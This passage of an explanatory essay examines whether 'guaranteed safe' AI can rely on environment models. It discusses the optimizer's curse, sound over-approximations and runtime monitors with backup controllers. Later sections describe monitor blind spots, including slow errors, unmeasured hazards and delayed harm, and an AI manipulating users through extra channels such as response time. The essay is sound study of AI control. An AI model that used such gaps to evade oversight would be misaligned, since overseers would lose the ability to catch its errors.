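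A self-driving car in rush-hour traffic has no such interface. Seshia and colleagues write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need, let alone all the ways they could behave. If a variable is missing from the model, the modeller has no range of values to try, just as with a term missing from an equation. A modeller can allow for wet leaves that reduce a tyre's grip, but not for a mattress falling off a truck if nobody has thought of it.

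People also change their behavior in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Suppose a car's safety proof assumes that one driver in a thousand will cut in dangerously close. If drivers learn that the car always brakes for them, the figure may rise to one in a hundred. The car's braking would then have made the model wrong, even if it was accurate when the engineers finished it.

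An AI system can also change its surroundings more directly. One that manages an electricity grid might lower prices at night, which would change when people charge their cars. The demand records engineers used to build the environment model would no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise developers to *assume* that conditions will shift. In that case, using the system moves the application domain away from the validation domain, and a more capable system can move it farther.

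Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue more generally, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system, such as a piece of pure mathematics, where nothing from outside can interfere. They were writing about models of groundwater and radioactive waste, on which governments base decisions about public safety.

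"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) gives the example of a person who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person has gone out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it did not allow for such circumstances. Models of nature are always incomplete in this way. Geologists measure rock at a few places and have to guess the rest, models leave out processes smaller than their grid cells, and the measurements depend on assumptions of their own. A model can also match the observations because two of its errors cancel each other out.

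Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never prove it. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers later checked the predictions of groundwater models. None of the five had predicted accurately. Typically, the modellers had either misunderstood how the system worked or failed to anticipate a change in it, such as a change in climate.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some modellers consider validation essential while others, including Oreskes and colleagues, consider it impossible. Taken strictly, the logical argument against validation applies to every statement about the world, even that a well-built bridge will be standing tomorrow. It therefore cannot show that models of an AI system's surroundings are any worse than an engineer's model of a bridge.

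Far more outside influences can affect a city over ten years than a chip in a sealed case over one day. This openness makes the environment model more likely to be wrong. It also makes the probability of error hard to estimate, because past success becomes a poor guide. The five groundwater models are stronger evidence than the logical argument, although five is a small number.

### How a search for good plans finds the model's mistakes

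The AI system compares many plans and picks one that looks good in the environment model, so it will tend to favour plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, as the simulated robots did when they learned to slide along walls. The argument so far has left out this effect by treating the model's errors as unrelated to the choice of plan.

Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 plans that are all equally risky, and the model's estimate of each plan's safety has an independent error that follows a bell curve centered on zero. The largest of the 1,000 errors will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the plan that looks safest will look that much safer than it is.

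Suppose each plan really has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, and the model's estimates are typically off by a factor of about three (half a power of ten) in either direction. The safest-looking plan will then appear to have a risk of about 1 in 42,000, even though the model is unbiased on a logarithmic scale.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It grows slowly with the number of plans, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans to 4.9 for a million. It is milder when the plans differ in true safety. If those differences are as large as the errors, only half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is due to error, and the search still finds a plan much safer than average. The effect can also be smaller if the errors of different plans are correlated.

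The problem remains even if the verifier only passes or fails plans. Suppose one in 10,000 passing plans passes only because of an error in the environment model. A passing plan picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being one of these. Now suppose an AI system generates 10,000 passing plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted profit. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them depends on the error. If the error also makes that plan's predicted profit larger than it could really be, the system will probably choose it.

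An ε measured on ordinary plans may be far too low for the plans that a powerful optimiser selects, so any test of the model should use plans from the same search.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger for the safety specification. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A stand-in for harm that works well in normal situations may fail when an AI system optimises against it, so the specification may need to be very accurate. They also want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to push further. But the system will still try to do its task as well as possible, and an error in the environment model can make a dangerous way of doing the task look like the best one.

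### Can an adequate environment model exist?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues against the design in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues that developers who have proved a system safe in an environment model still have to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

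Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. This objection is weaker against a verifier that checks each plan instead of the network. The objection about modelling reality is harder to answer, because nobody knows everything such a model would need to include. For example, a DNA machine might have to prove its products safe for humans, but Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists cannot yet explain all the DNA and RNA in the human body. Other critics add that engineers have formally verified software for spacecraft and cars, but have never proved that the spacecraft will land or that the car will not crash.

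Supporters reply that the machine could refuse any sequence that biologists have not approved. That would work, and it could be very useful. But the proof would then show only that the machine outputs approved sequences, not that those sequences are harmless. Their safety would depend on the biologists' judgement, which the proof does not cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. One is that the environment model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This works well for uncertainties that somebody has identified. For example, an engineer who is unsure of a tyre's grip can require the proof to hold for every plausible value. It does not help with hazards nobody has identified, such as the mattress on the road, unless the model allows for a much wider range of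 behaviour than anyone can justify case by case. The next section examines that approach.

An AI system's ability to plan is only limited evidence that a world model accurate enough for a safety proof is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a system can predict the world that well, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. Such a system must have learned a good deal about how the world works, but a planner needs to know much less than a verifier does. A burglar needs only one open window and can try another if the first is locked, while somebody proving a house secure has to know about every window. The planner's knowledge may also be in a neural network where nobody can inspect it, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both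 highly accurate and understandable. An AI system with a poor model of the world can also cause serious harm by accident.

Their broadest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and an environment model at least makes them explicit. This is their most convincing reply as a comparison between methods, because regulators and outside experts can dispute a written assumption more easily than one hidden in training data. It supports building environment models, but it gives no reason to believe the probability calculated from them.

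Dalrymple and colleagues overstate the case when they suggest that if no accurate enough model is possible, then presumably no method could ensure safety. Restricting what a system can reach may require a model of a locked room instead of a model of society. Testing has faults, but it uses the real surroundings, so it can reveal an effect that nobody thought to include in a model, which a proof cannot do.

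Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the basic laws of physics are known, and there is good reason to think that current theories are completely accurate in the conditions where people and computers operate. In the terms used by Ord and colleagues, a model derived from those laws would very probably rest on an adequate *theory*, but the *model* itself might not be adequate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations would be immense. They also concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

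The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics involved, but their model neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which contributed most of the energy. They predicted an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

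## Can a bound on the model's error be built into the proof?

The proof that a ball dropped from 60 m lands within 3.9 seconds failed for the basketball because the model left out the air. An engineer could still prove a weaker claim without knowing the exact law of air resistance. Suppose we know only that the drag coefficient stays between 0 and 0.6, though it may change during the fall. The fall is fastest, at 3.50 seconds, if the coefficient is 0 throughout, and slowest, at 4.45 seconds, if it is 0.6 throughout. Every basketball that fits this assumption therefore lands within that range, including the real one, which takes 4.29 seconds.

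A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. If a property holds for every behaviour the model allows, it also holds for the real behaviour, which is one of them. The proof therefore doesn't require the model to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want environment models to over-approximate all the future effects that matter to the safety specification, though they add "if feasible".

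The claim that a model is sound is still a claim about the world. The new theorem assumes still air, so it does not cover a ball dropped into a rising wind. In the formula for the risk left by a proof, the probability that the model is wrong becomes the probability that reality lies outside the set of behaviours the model allows. A wider set lowers that probability but weakens the theorem. If we let the drag coefficient go up to 2.0, the top of the National Research Council's range, we can prove only that the ball lands within 6.42 seconds.

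### Probabilities, possibilities and ranges of probability

Suppose a self-driving car meets a driver who may cut in dangerously close. If the driver does, the car has a 1 in 100 chance of a collision, and otherwise it has none. The modeller can describe the driver in three ways.

| Description | Assumption about the driver | Proved limit on the chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Cuts in once in 1,000 encounters | 1 in 100,000 |
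| Set of probability distributions | Cuts in with some probability between 0 and 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nondeterminism | May or may not cut in | 1 in 100 |

A nondeterministic model lists what could happen without giving probabilities, so the proof has to hold even if the driver cuts in every time. This is the safest description, but it gives the weakest limit because a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. A set of probability distributions is a compromise between this and a single distribution, and a probability box is such a set for a single quantity. If the rate of cutting in later rises to 1 in 100, a limit proved for a single lower rate may fail, but one proved for a set that includes the new rate still holds.

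One model can use all three. An engineer might give probabilities for sensor noise, which the manufacturer has measured many times, a range for the grip of a tyre, and only a list of possibilities for what a pedestrian will do. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for environment models that handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on.

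### How fast a small error grows

Many environment models consist of equations that describe how a system changes continuously. Suppose the model's equations are wrong by at most ε per unit of time, and the model and the real system start in the same state. The gap between them then grows for two reasons. The faulty equations keep adding new error, at a rate of at most ε. The system also magnifies the gap that already exists, because two nearby paths move apart at a rate of up to L times the distance between them. Together,

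rate of growth of the gap ≤ ε + L × gap

Solving this gives a limit on the gap after time T:

gap ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

In other systems, nearby paths converge. If they do so at a rate λ (lambda), the system keeps shrinking the old error while the equations add new error, and the gap never exceeds ε/λ. The table shows both limits for ε = 0.001, with L and λ equal to 1.

| Time T | Largest gap if paths separate | Largest gap if paths converge |
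|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 485,000 | 0.001 |

When paths separate, better equations extend the useful period only slightly. The proof can guarantee a gap below 0.1 up to T = 4.6. Equations ten times as accurate extend this to 6.9, and equations a thousand times as accurate extend it to 11.5.

When paths converge, even a crude model can support an error bound that holds however long the model runs. Suppose a room loses a tenth of its excess heat to the outside every hour, and the model omits heat from people and computers, which adds at most 0.2 degrees per hour. The predicted temperature will never be wrong by more than 0.2/0.1, or 2 degrees. Engineers can often create this convergence. For example, cruise control keeps returning a car to its set speed, so an error in the model of the engine or the hill does not accumulate.

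Another way to limit the gap is to shorten the period the proof covers. Supporters of the guaranteed-safe design suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. In the example, if each period lasts one unit of time and engineers measure the system's state at the start, the equations add at most 0.0017 to the gap, and any measurement error grows by a factor of at most 2.7. But the proof then covers only harm that occurs within the period. A plan that does damage ten years later could pass every earlier check, unless the specification also rules out its early steps.

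### The dispute over the hawkmoth effect

The table gives worst cases, and researchers disagree about how often real models come close to them. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, consider fish that breed every week in a pond. The number r is the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster uses a standard model in which next week's population is

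4r(1 − r)

The true law is slightly different. It can be written as

4r(1 − r) − 0.08u(1 − 4u), where u = r(1 − r)

The two laws' predictions never differ by more than 0.005 after one week, and their curves are hard to tell apart on a graph. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting populations close to the true one and followed them under both laws. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but barely overlapped after eight. The forecaster gave very little probability to the population that occurred and high probability to others.

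This is roughly what we would expect from the way errors grow. In the forecaster's model, the distance between nearby populations doubles in a typical week, so an error of 0.005 added every week grows to about 0.08 after four weeks. After eight weeks it exceeds 1, the whole range of possible populations.

To check that the starting point was not unlucky, Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 random starts. After eight weeks, the forecasts agreed with the truth in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first example. They also tested the four-week forecasts by simulating a casino that began with £1,000,000 and took bets on the population four weeks ahead, using the model's probabilities to set the odds. Nine gamblers with simple strategies and no extra information bet against it. In 2,048 runs, most casinos went bust after a few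 rounds, and none survived more than 40.

Small differences in the starting state can also produce large differences later, which is called the butterfly effect. A forecaster can allow for it by calculating with many possible starting states. Frigg and colleagues argue that no comparable remedy exists for errors in the equations, and they call the damage from such errors the hawkmoth effect. They claim that even the slightest structural error compromises the probabilities from a nonlinear model, one in which effects are not proportional to causes. They want anyone who relies on such a model for predictions to show first that it is structurally stable, meaning roughly that small changes to its equations change its behaviour only slightly. They cite a theorem by Stephen Smale that some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved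 that forecasts will generally diverge as theirs did.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small structural differences sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, a European weather model predicted the landfall accurately, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. The ozone hole appears in atmospheric models only if they include certain chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. But in climate modellers' experience, most small changes to a model do not alter its results much.

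They also dispute the mathematical argument. If a system is structurally stable, *every* sufficiently similar model will behave in nearly the same way. A system can fail this condition because of a single similar model that behaves differently, and even that model need not produce large errors. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict its motions extremely well.

Their objection to the fish example is that the error after one step is a poor measure of how similar two models are. They prove that adding a small enough amount of any function to a model like the forecaster's keeps the one-step error as small as one likes. Some of the resulting models will stay close to the original forever and others will soon diverge from it, so an example of divergence does not show what a typical modelling error would do. They add that the alteration in the fish example is small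 for populations between 0 and 1 but large outside that range. This point is less convincing, because the pond's population can never be outside that range.

Nabergall and colleagues conclude that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides agree structural error can be a serious worry in some cases, and differ mainly about how widely this worry applies. Lam also points out that Smale's theorem does not prevent particular classes of climate models from being stable.

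Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger argument about what is typical in forecasting, since one invented pond cannot establish a general rule. But a verifier who knows only that the model's one-step error is at most 0.005 needs a sound proof that covers every law within that distance, including the ones that diverge quickly, even if such laws are rare. In the fish model, the gap between two populations can grow by a factor of up to four in a week, so the guaranteed limit on the gap after n weeks is 0.005 × (4ⁿ − 1)/3. That limit is 0.43 after four weeks and 109 after eight, although no two populations can differ by more than 1.

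Engineers can get a tighter bound if they know more about the error than its size. For example, an engineer may know that friction always removes energy, which excludes many of the laws that a bound on size alone would allow.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

When a system moves in separate steps, the uncertainty may concern the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose a machine's chance of failing at each step is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.003, whatever has happened before. Its chance of failing within 100 steps then lies between

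1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095 and 1 − 0.997^100 = 0.26

The range holds even if the chance of failure changes from step to step or depends on the machine's history, as long as it stays within the limits. After 1,000 steps the range is 0.63 to 0.95.

Most systems also make choices, which engineers commonly represent with a Markov decision process. This is a model with a list of states, such as a robot's possible positions, and a list of actions available in each state. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, and earlier history makes no difference. If the engineers do not know these probabilities exactly, they can give a set of possible distributions, P(s, a), for each state s and action a. The smallest probability of harm within n steps that a controller can guarantee is then

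V_n(s) = min over a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_(n−1)(s′) ]

Here s′ is a possible next state and p(s′) is its probability. The calculation starts from V_0, which is 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others, and harmful states keep the value 1 throughout. For each action, the computer finds the distribution that makes harm most likely, then picks the action with the lowest worst-case probability of harm. Repeating this step n times gives both a plan and a proved limit on its risk.

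Planning for the worst case can reverse a decision. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse mostly by using the main corridor. The robot identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a good route, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts missing from its data also use it. Suppose the best estimates of the collision risk are 0.002 per trip in the corridor and 0.001 in the shortcut. A robot that relies on these estimates will take the shortcut. If the data can only narrow the risk to between 0.001 and 0.003 in the corridor and between 0 and 0.05 in the shortcut, a robot that uses the worst-case equation will take the corridor.

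The equation can also be much too pessimistic, because it uses the worst distribution separately at every step. Suppose a robot passes a gate twice, and harm occurs only if the gate is open the first time and shut the second. The gate is open with a fixed probability q, independently on each pass, and the engineers know only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8. The true probability of harm is q(1 − q), which can't exceed 0.25. But the equation uses q = 0.8 for the first pass and q = 0.2 for the second, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is still a valid upper limit. Keeping q the same throughout would give a tighter one, but that kind of calculation is usually much harder for large systems.

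### Estimating the bound from tests

For a few systems, engineers can derive the limits on ε or on the probabilities from physical laws. For the others, they have to estimate the limits by comparing the model with reality.

Suppose the specification requires a robot to stay at least 0.5 m from people. The engineers choose 99 situations at random, run each one in the simulator and in the real building, and record how much closer the robot came to a person in reality than in simulation. The largest difference is 0.2 m. If the next situation is drawn in the same way, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that its difference will be larger than all 99 before it. The engineers therefore require a proof that the robot stays at least 0.7 m away in simulation, and they can then expect it to stay at least 0.5 m away in reality with 99% probability.

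This argument doesn't require knowing why the simulator is wrong or what shape its errors have, so it is attractive for complicated simulators. But the bound is statistical, so reality can exceed it. The 3/N rule that limits ε after N error-free tests also applies here. About 60 tests give 95% confidence that the largest difference seen covers at least 95% of situations, and about 3,000 tests give the same confidence for 99.9%. Even then, a robot that meets 1,000 situations a day could exceed the margin about once a day.

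As with ε, the tests have to resemble the situations the system will meet later. Delgrange criticises current estimates of the error in learned world models because they tend to be conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the system has already explored every state. Neither assumption remains true once a robot learns a new behaviour and goes to places where it has collected little data. The warehouse shortcut is an example, since tests in the corridor would not have included the forklifts.

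Safe policy improvement is one approach that Delgrange builds on. The system keeps every model that is consistent with its data, and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. Where the system has little data, many models remain, and an untried route will usually look dangerous under some of them. The method has worked in small problems with data collected in advance, but it needs a lot of data and does not scale to general environments. Delgrange proposes bounds that the system would update as it moves around, so that each prediction comes with a measure of how far to trust it in that place. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and recent theory for larger neural systems has not yet led to a practical algorithm that uses the world model to act.

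Berger and Smith describe a test of whether a measured error carries over to new conditions. Researchers drove a car seven times over a road with two potholes, compared the forces on its suspension with a computer model's predictions, and estimated the discrepancy. They then had to predict the forces on a different vehicle without seeing its measurements. For the heaviest jolt, the model alone was far off, but the model plus the old discrepancy predicted the force correctly. The correction worked less well for a smaller jolt about two seconds later. Berger and Smith conclude that a computer model can help with extrapolation only if its discrepancy extrapolates too, and that this is "not at all obvious". The road was the same and the new vehicle was still a car, so conditions had changed much less than they might for an AI system in a city.

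### When a sound bound proves nothing

Engineers who doubt their bound can widen it, but the system then has to be more cautious. Suppose a self-driving car can see 25 m ahead and must be able to stop within that distance. If its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², it can travel at up to 72 km/h. If the model has to allow for ice at any point, the brakes may achieve only 1 m/s², and the safe speed falls to 25 km/h. If it must also allow for an object appearing 1 m in front of the car, the limit is about 5 km/h, a walking pace. If objects can appear at any distance, the proof is still sound, but the verifier will reject every plan in which the car moves.

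Supporters of the guaranteed-safe design believe that useful bounds are often possible because safety seldom requires exact predictions. To show that a machine will not overheat, engineers may need to prove only that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. Supporters cite a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers modeled it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat human players.

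The springs show that a simplified model can be good enough for a difficult task, but they are not a sound over-approximation. Even supporters note that nobody has certified a bound on the springs' error. Mistakes that would invalidate a safety proof were also acceptable for the robot, since a bad prediction loses it only a point.

Their example from biology is closer to a real over-approximation. Predicting exactly how ill a virus would make somebody is hopeless, so supporters suggest checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. The test would reject some harmless and even useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies, and supporters accept this. It also depends on complete lists of surface proteins and of the ways a virus can enter a cell. Even with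 complete lists, it would establish only that a virus is not infectious, and a sequence that codes for a bacterial toxin could do harm without producing any virus.

Hatfield-Dodds, who objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of reality is still unknown, does not believe that anyone can produce sound over-approximations tight enough to prove important safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the method is feasible, but AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. Supporters concede part of this. They recommend the method where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour does not dominate, as in electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

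Human psychology is the hardest case, because a capable AI system might learn to manipulate the people who use it. Another critic asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. One response is to limit the information that reaches people instead of modelling how they react to it. Suppose the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or withhold it, so each use lets it choose one bit of information. After 20 uses, it has chosen among about a million sequences of messages. If people are safe from any influence of fewer than N bits, a system that they use fewer than N times cannot manipulate them.

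This is an over-approximation because it allows any reaction once the limit is passed. But nobody knows a safe value for N, and the system might convey extra information through its response time. The method also excludes most of what people use chatbots for, since a request for advice or a document summary has many acceptable answers.

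## What can be done when the error cannot be bounded in advance?

A sound over-approximation needs a bound on the environment model's error, but in an open-ended environment it may be impossible to find a useful bound before the system starts running. Engineers can instead compare the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup controller when they don't match. They can also prove a narrower claim that depends on fewer assumptions about the environment.

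### Checking the model while the system runs

A safety proof applies to a real system only while the system behaves as the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use the proved model to derive conditions that a computer can check during operation. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller sets the flow f, between −1 litre per second (draining) and 1 (filling), and has to wait up to ε seconds before it can change the setting. If the tank holds x litres and its maximum is m, the proof requires

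f ≤ (m − x)/ε

With 95 litres in a 100-litre tank and 10 seconds between settings, the flow can be at most 0.5 litres per second.

The simplest alarm would go off when the tank holds more than 100 litres, but by then it has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer use three earlier checks:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. If the control program asks for 0.8 litres per second when the limit is 0.5, a command already proved safe replaces it. The program itself can therefore be unverified.
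- The *model monitor* compares each reading with the model. After 10 seconds at 0.3 litres per second, a tank that held 95 litres should hold 98. If it holds 99.5, a valve may have stuck or water may be coming in from somewhere else.
- The *prediction monitor* leaves room for errors of a limited size. If an unknown inflow could add up to 0.1 litres per second, the highest permitted setting falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

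A theorem prover derives the conditions from the model, because people who write them by hand easily miss a case. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues later carried the approach through to working programs on ordinary robot hardware. They explain that safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check during operation.

Monitoring still requires a bound on the model's error. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system might be infinitely far from the model. But the bound has to cover only the time until the next reading. An unknown inflow of 0.1 litres per second adds 1 litre in 10 seconds and 8,640 litres in a day, so a controller that measures the level every 10 seconds can tolerate an error that would soon make an unmonitored tank overflow.

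### A backup plan that is always ready

When a monitor raises an alarm, a fallback has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that engineers use ModelPlex monitors in the same way, but these monitors also check whether the environment complies with the model.

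The original Simplex design requires a proof that the baseline controller is safe, which is hard to produce for complicated systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe.
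3. The decision module checks the plan against the model. If the plan is safe under every disturbance the model allows, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, and can stop in 25 m. It checks its plan every half second, or every 10 m. With an obstacle 44 m ahead, the car can continue for half a second and then brake, which takes 35 m in all. Half a second later, the obstacle is only 34 m ahead, so the car no longer has the 35 m it would need to continue for another half second and then brake. The decision module rejects the new plan and follows the stored one, which is to brake now. The car stops 9 m short of the obstacle.

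The safety proof is short because the system starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one. This remains true even if both controllers are faulty, or if a check takes too long and the module abandons the check. We only have to prove that the system can still recover after the advanced controller's next command, not that the controller will behave well for a year.

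A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control under three conditions: all its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft steered by imperfect neural networks. When 15 aircraft flew across a circle from all sides, two collided under the networks alone. With the checks, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

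The checks assume an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this a great burden because ordinary control theory assumes it too, but a wrong model can make the backup fail at the same time as the main controller. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car at only 1 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 200 m to stop, and the stored plan fails. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest designing the backup around weaker assumptions than the main system. A backup that allowed for ice would work here, although the car would have to drive much more slowly.

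Each plan must also end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and aircraft can fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes. But stopping an electricity grid or a hospital ventilator is dangerous. Even pulling a car over assumes that other drivers will not hit it.

### How long a small error can stay hidden

A monitor that compares a model's predictions with sensor readings must allow some disagreement, because sensors are noisy and every model simplifies. A small, steady error can fall within that allowance and go undetected until enough readings have accumulated.

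Suppose the differences between readings and predictions follow a bell curve, and a missing effect shifts them all upward by δ standard deviations. The average of n independent differences has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single one. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1%, the alarm threshold must lie 3.09 of these smaller standard deviations above zero. To detect the shift 90% of the time, the shift must lie another 1.28 above the threshold. Therefore

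δ√n = 3.09 + 1.28, so n = (4.37/δ)²

For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives about 480 readings.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Readings needed | At one per minute | At one per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 minutes | 20 days |
| 0.5 | 77 | 1.3 hours | 11 weeks |
| 0.2 | 480 | 8 hours | 16 months |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 32 hours | 5 years |
| 0.05 | 7,600 | 5 days | 21 years |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of readings needed to detect it. Checking the evidence after every reading can end the test sooner on average, but the number of readings needed still rises just as steeply as the shift gets smaller.

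These figures are optimistic because they assume independent readings. A room that is unusually warm now will probably still be warm in a minute. If successive differences have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily as the time between readings grows, about 19 readings carry as much information about the average as one independent reading. Detecting a shift of 0.2 then takes roughly 9,100 readings, or more than six days at one per minute.

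With 1,000 such tests running side by side, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about one false alarm per round, and operators may start to ignore the alarms. Lowering the rate to one in a million raises the number of independent readings needed from 480 to about 910.

The delay matters less if the safety margin is wide, because the system may stay safe while the evidence accumulates. The delay is more dangerous if the error grows over time, or if an AI system searching for good plans has found a way to exploit the error.

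Rare events are harder to monitor because each piece of evidence is an occurrence of the hazard. In the earlier example, a car's safety proof assumed that one driver in 1,000 cuts in dangerously close, but the true rate rose to one in 100. An alarm set to go off at the sixth such driver within 930 encounters has less than a 0.1% chance of going off if the assumed rate still holds, and about a 90% chance if the rate has risen to one in 100. At that higher rate, though, about nine drivers will cut in dangerously close over the 930 encounters. A monitor that had to count several events would be of little use if each one killed people.

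### Harm that a monitor cannot prevent

Ordinary software that detects an error can often stop and try something else, but a physical system has no way of "reverting time", as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. A monitor must therefore act while the harm is still avoidable. To keep cars at least a foot apart, for example, it has to check that each car has room to stop, because a collision may be inevitable by the time the gap is down to a foot.

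They prove that a backup can keep the system safe after a bad command, because it can replace the command before it takes effect. Their result for a wrong model is weaker. The theorem covers a backup that steps in where the departure from the model begins, but the departure becomes visible only through its physical effects. For example, if a machine that makes DNA has already shipped a sequence that turns out to be dangerous, a monitor can block the next order but can't undo the shipment.

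A monitor may not detect delayed harm until it is widespread. Suppose an AI system saves money by running a grid's transformers slightly hotter, and the environment model underestimates how quickly heat ages their insulation. Every temperature reading will match the model's predictions. The first transformers may fail years later, when all the others have aged too. The error is in the modelled link between temperature and ageing, which can be tested only by inspecting the insulation.

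A monitor also misses anything that nobody measures. Mitsch and Platzer note that the variables responsible for a model's accuracy may be impossible to measure directly. When a wheel slips, for example, the physical effect differs from the command, and a monitor has to infer the difference from other readings, such as the vehicle's motion. This works if the model says how the hidden quantity affects the measured ones. A hazard missing from the model altogether may have no sensor and no rule for inferring it, so the water-tank monitor, for example, would report nothing unusual if somebody poisoned the water.

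### Does monitoring contradict the guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can produce useful over-approximations for important safety properties and calls planning for runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

Supporters answer that engineers routinely add protection in case their assumptions fail. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a UK research programme, describes run-time monitoring as a form of defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. A boiler has a relief valve even though its designers have calculated that the walls will hold. Similarly, a proof can establish that the system is safe under certain assumptions, while a monitor checks some of them.

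This reply justifies the monitor, but anyone who makes it has to accept Hatfield-Dodds's point about the word "guarantee". One researcher who works on the method has acknowledged that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if proof is only one of several layers.

How much the extra layer helps depends on how many model failures it catches in time. In the earlier example, a 1% doubt about the model raised the total risk from the proved limit of one in a billion to about 1 in 1,000. A monitor and backup that prevented nine-tenths of the resulting harm would lower the total to about 1 in 10,000, which is still 100,000 times the proved limit. They would help less if the monitor used the same environment model as the proof, because it would have the same gaps.

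### Proving a narrower claim

Engineers can sometimes close an open environment instead of describing it more accurately. The delivery robot in the warehouse was in danger because its model left out the forklifts in a shortcut. A barrier that keeps forklifts out makes the simpler model correct. The proof then depends on the barrier, which somebody can inspect every morning, instead of on how forklift drivers behave. However, the robot can work only where such barriers are practical.

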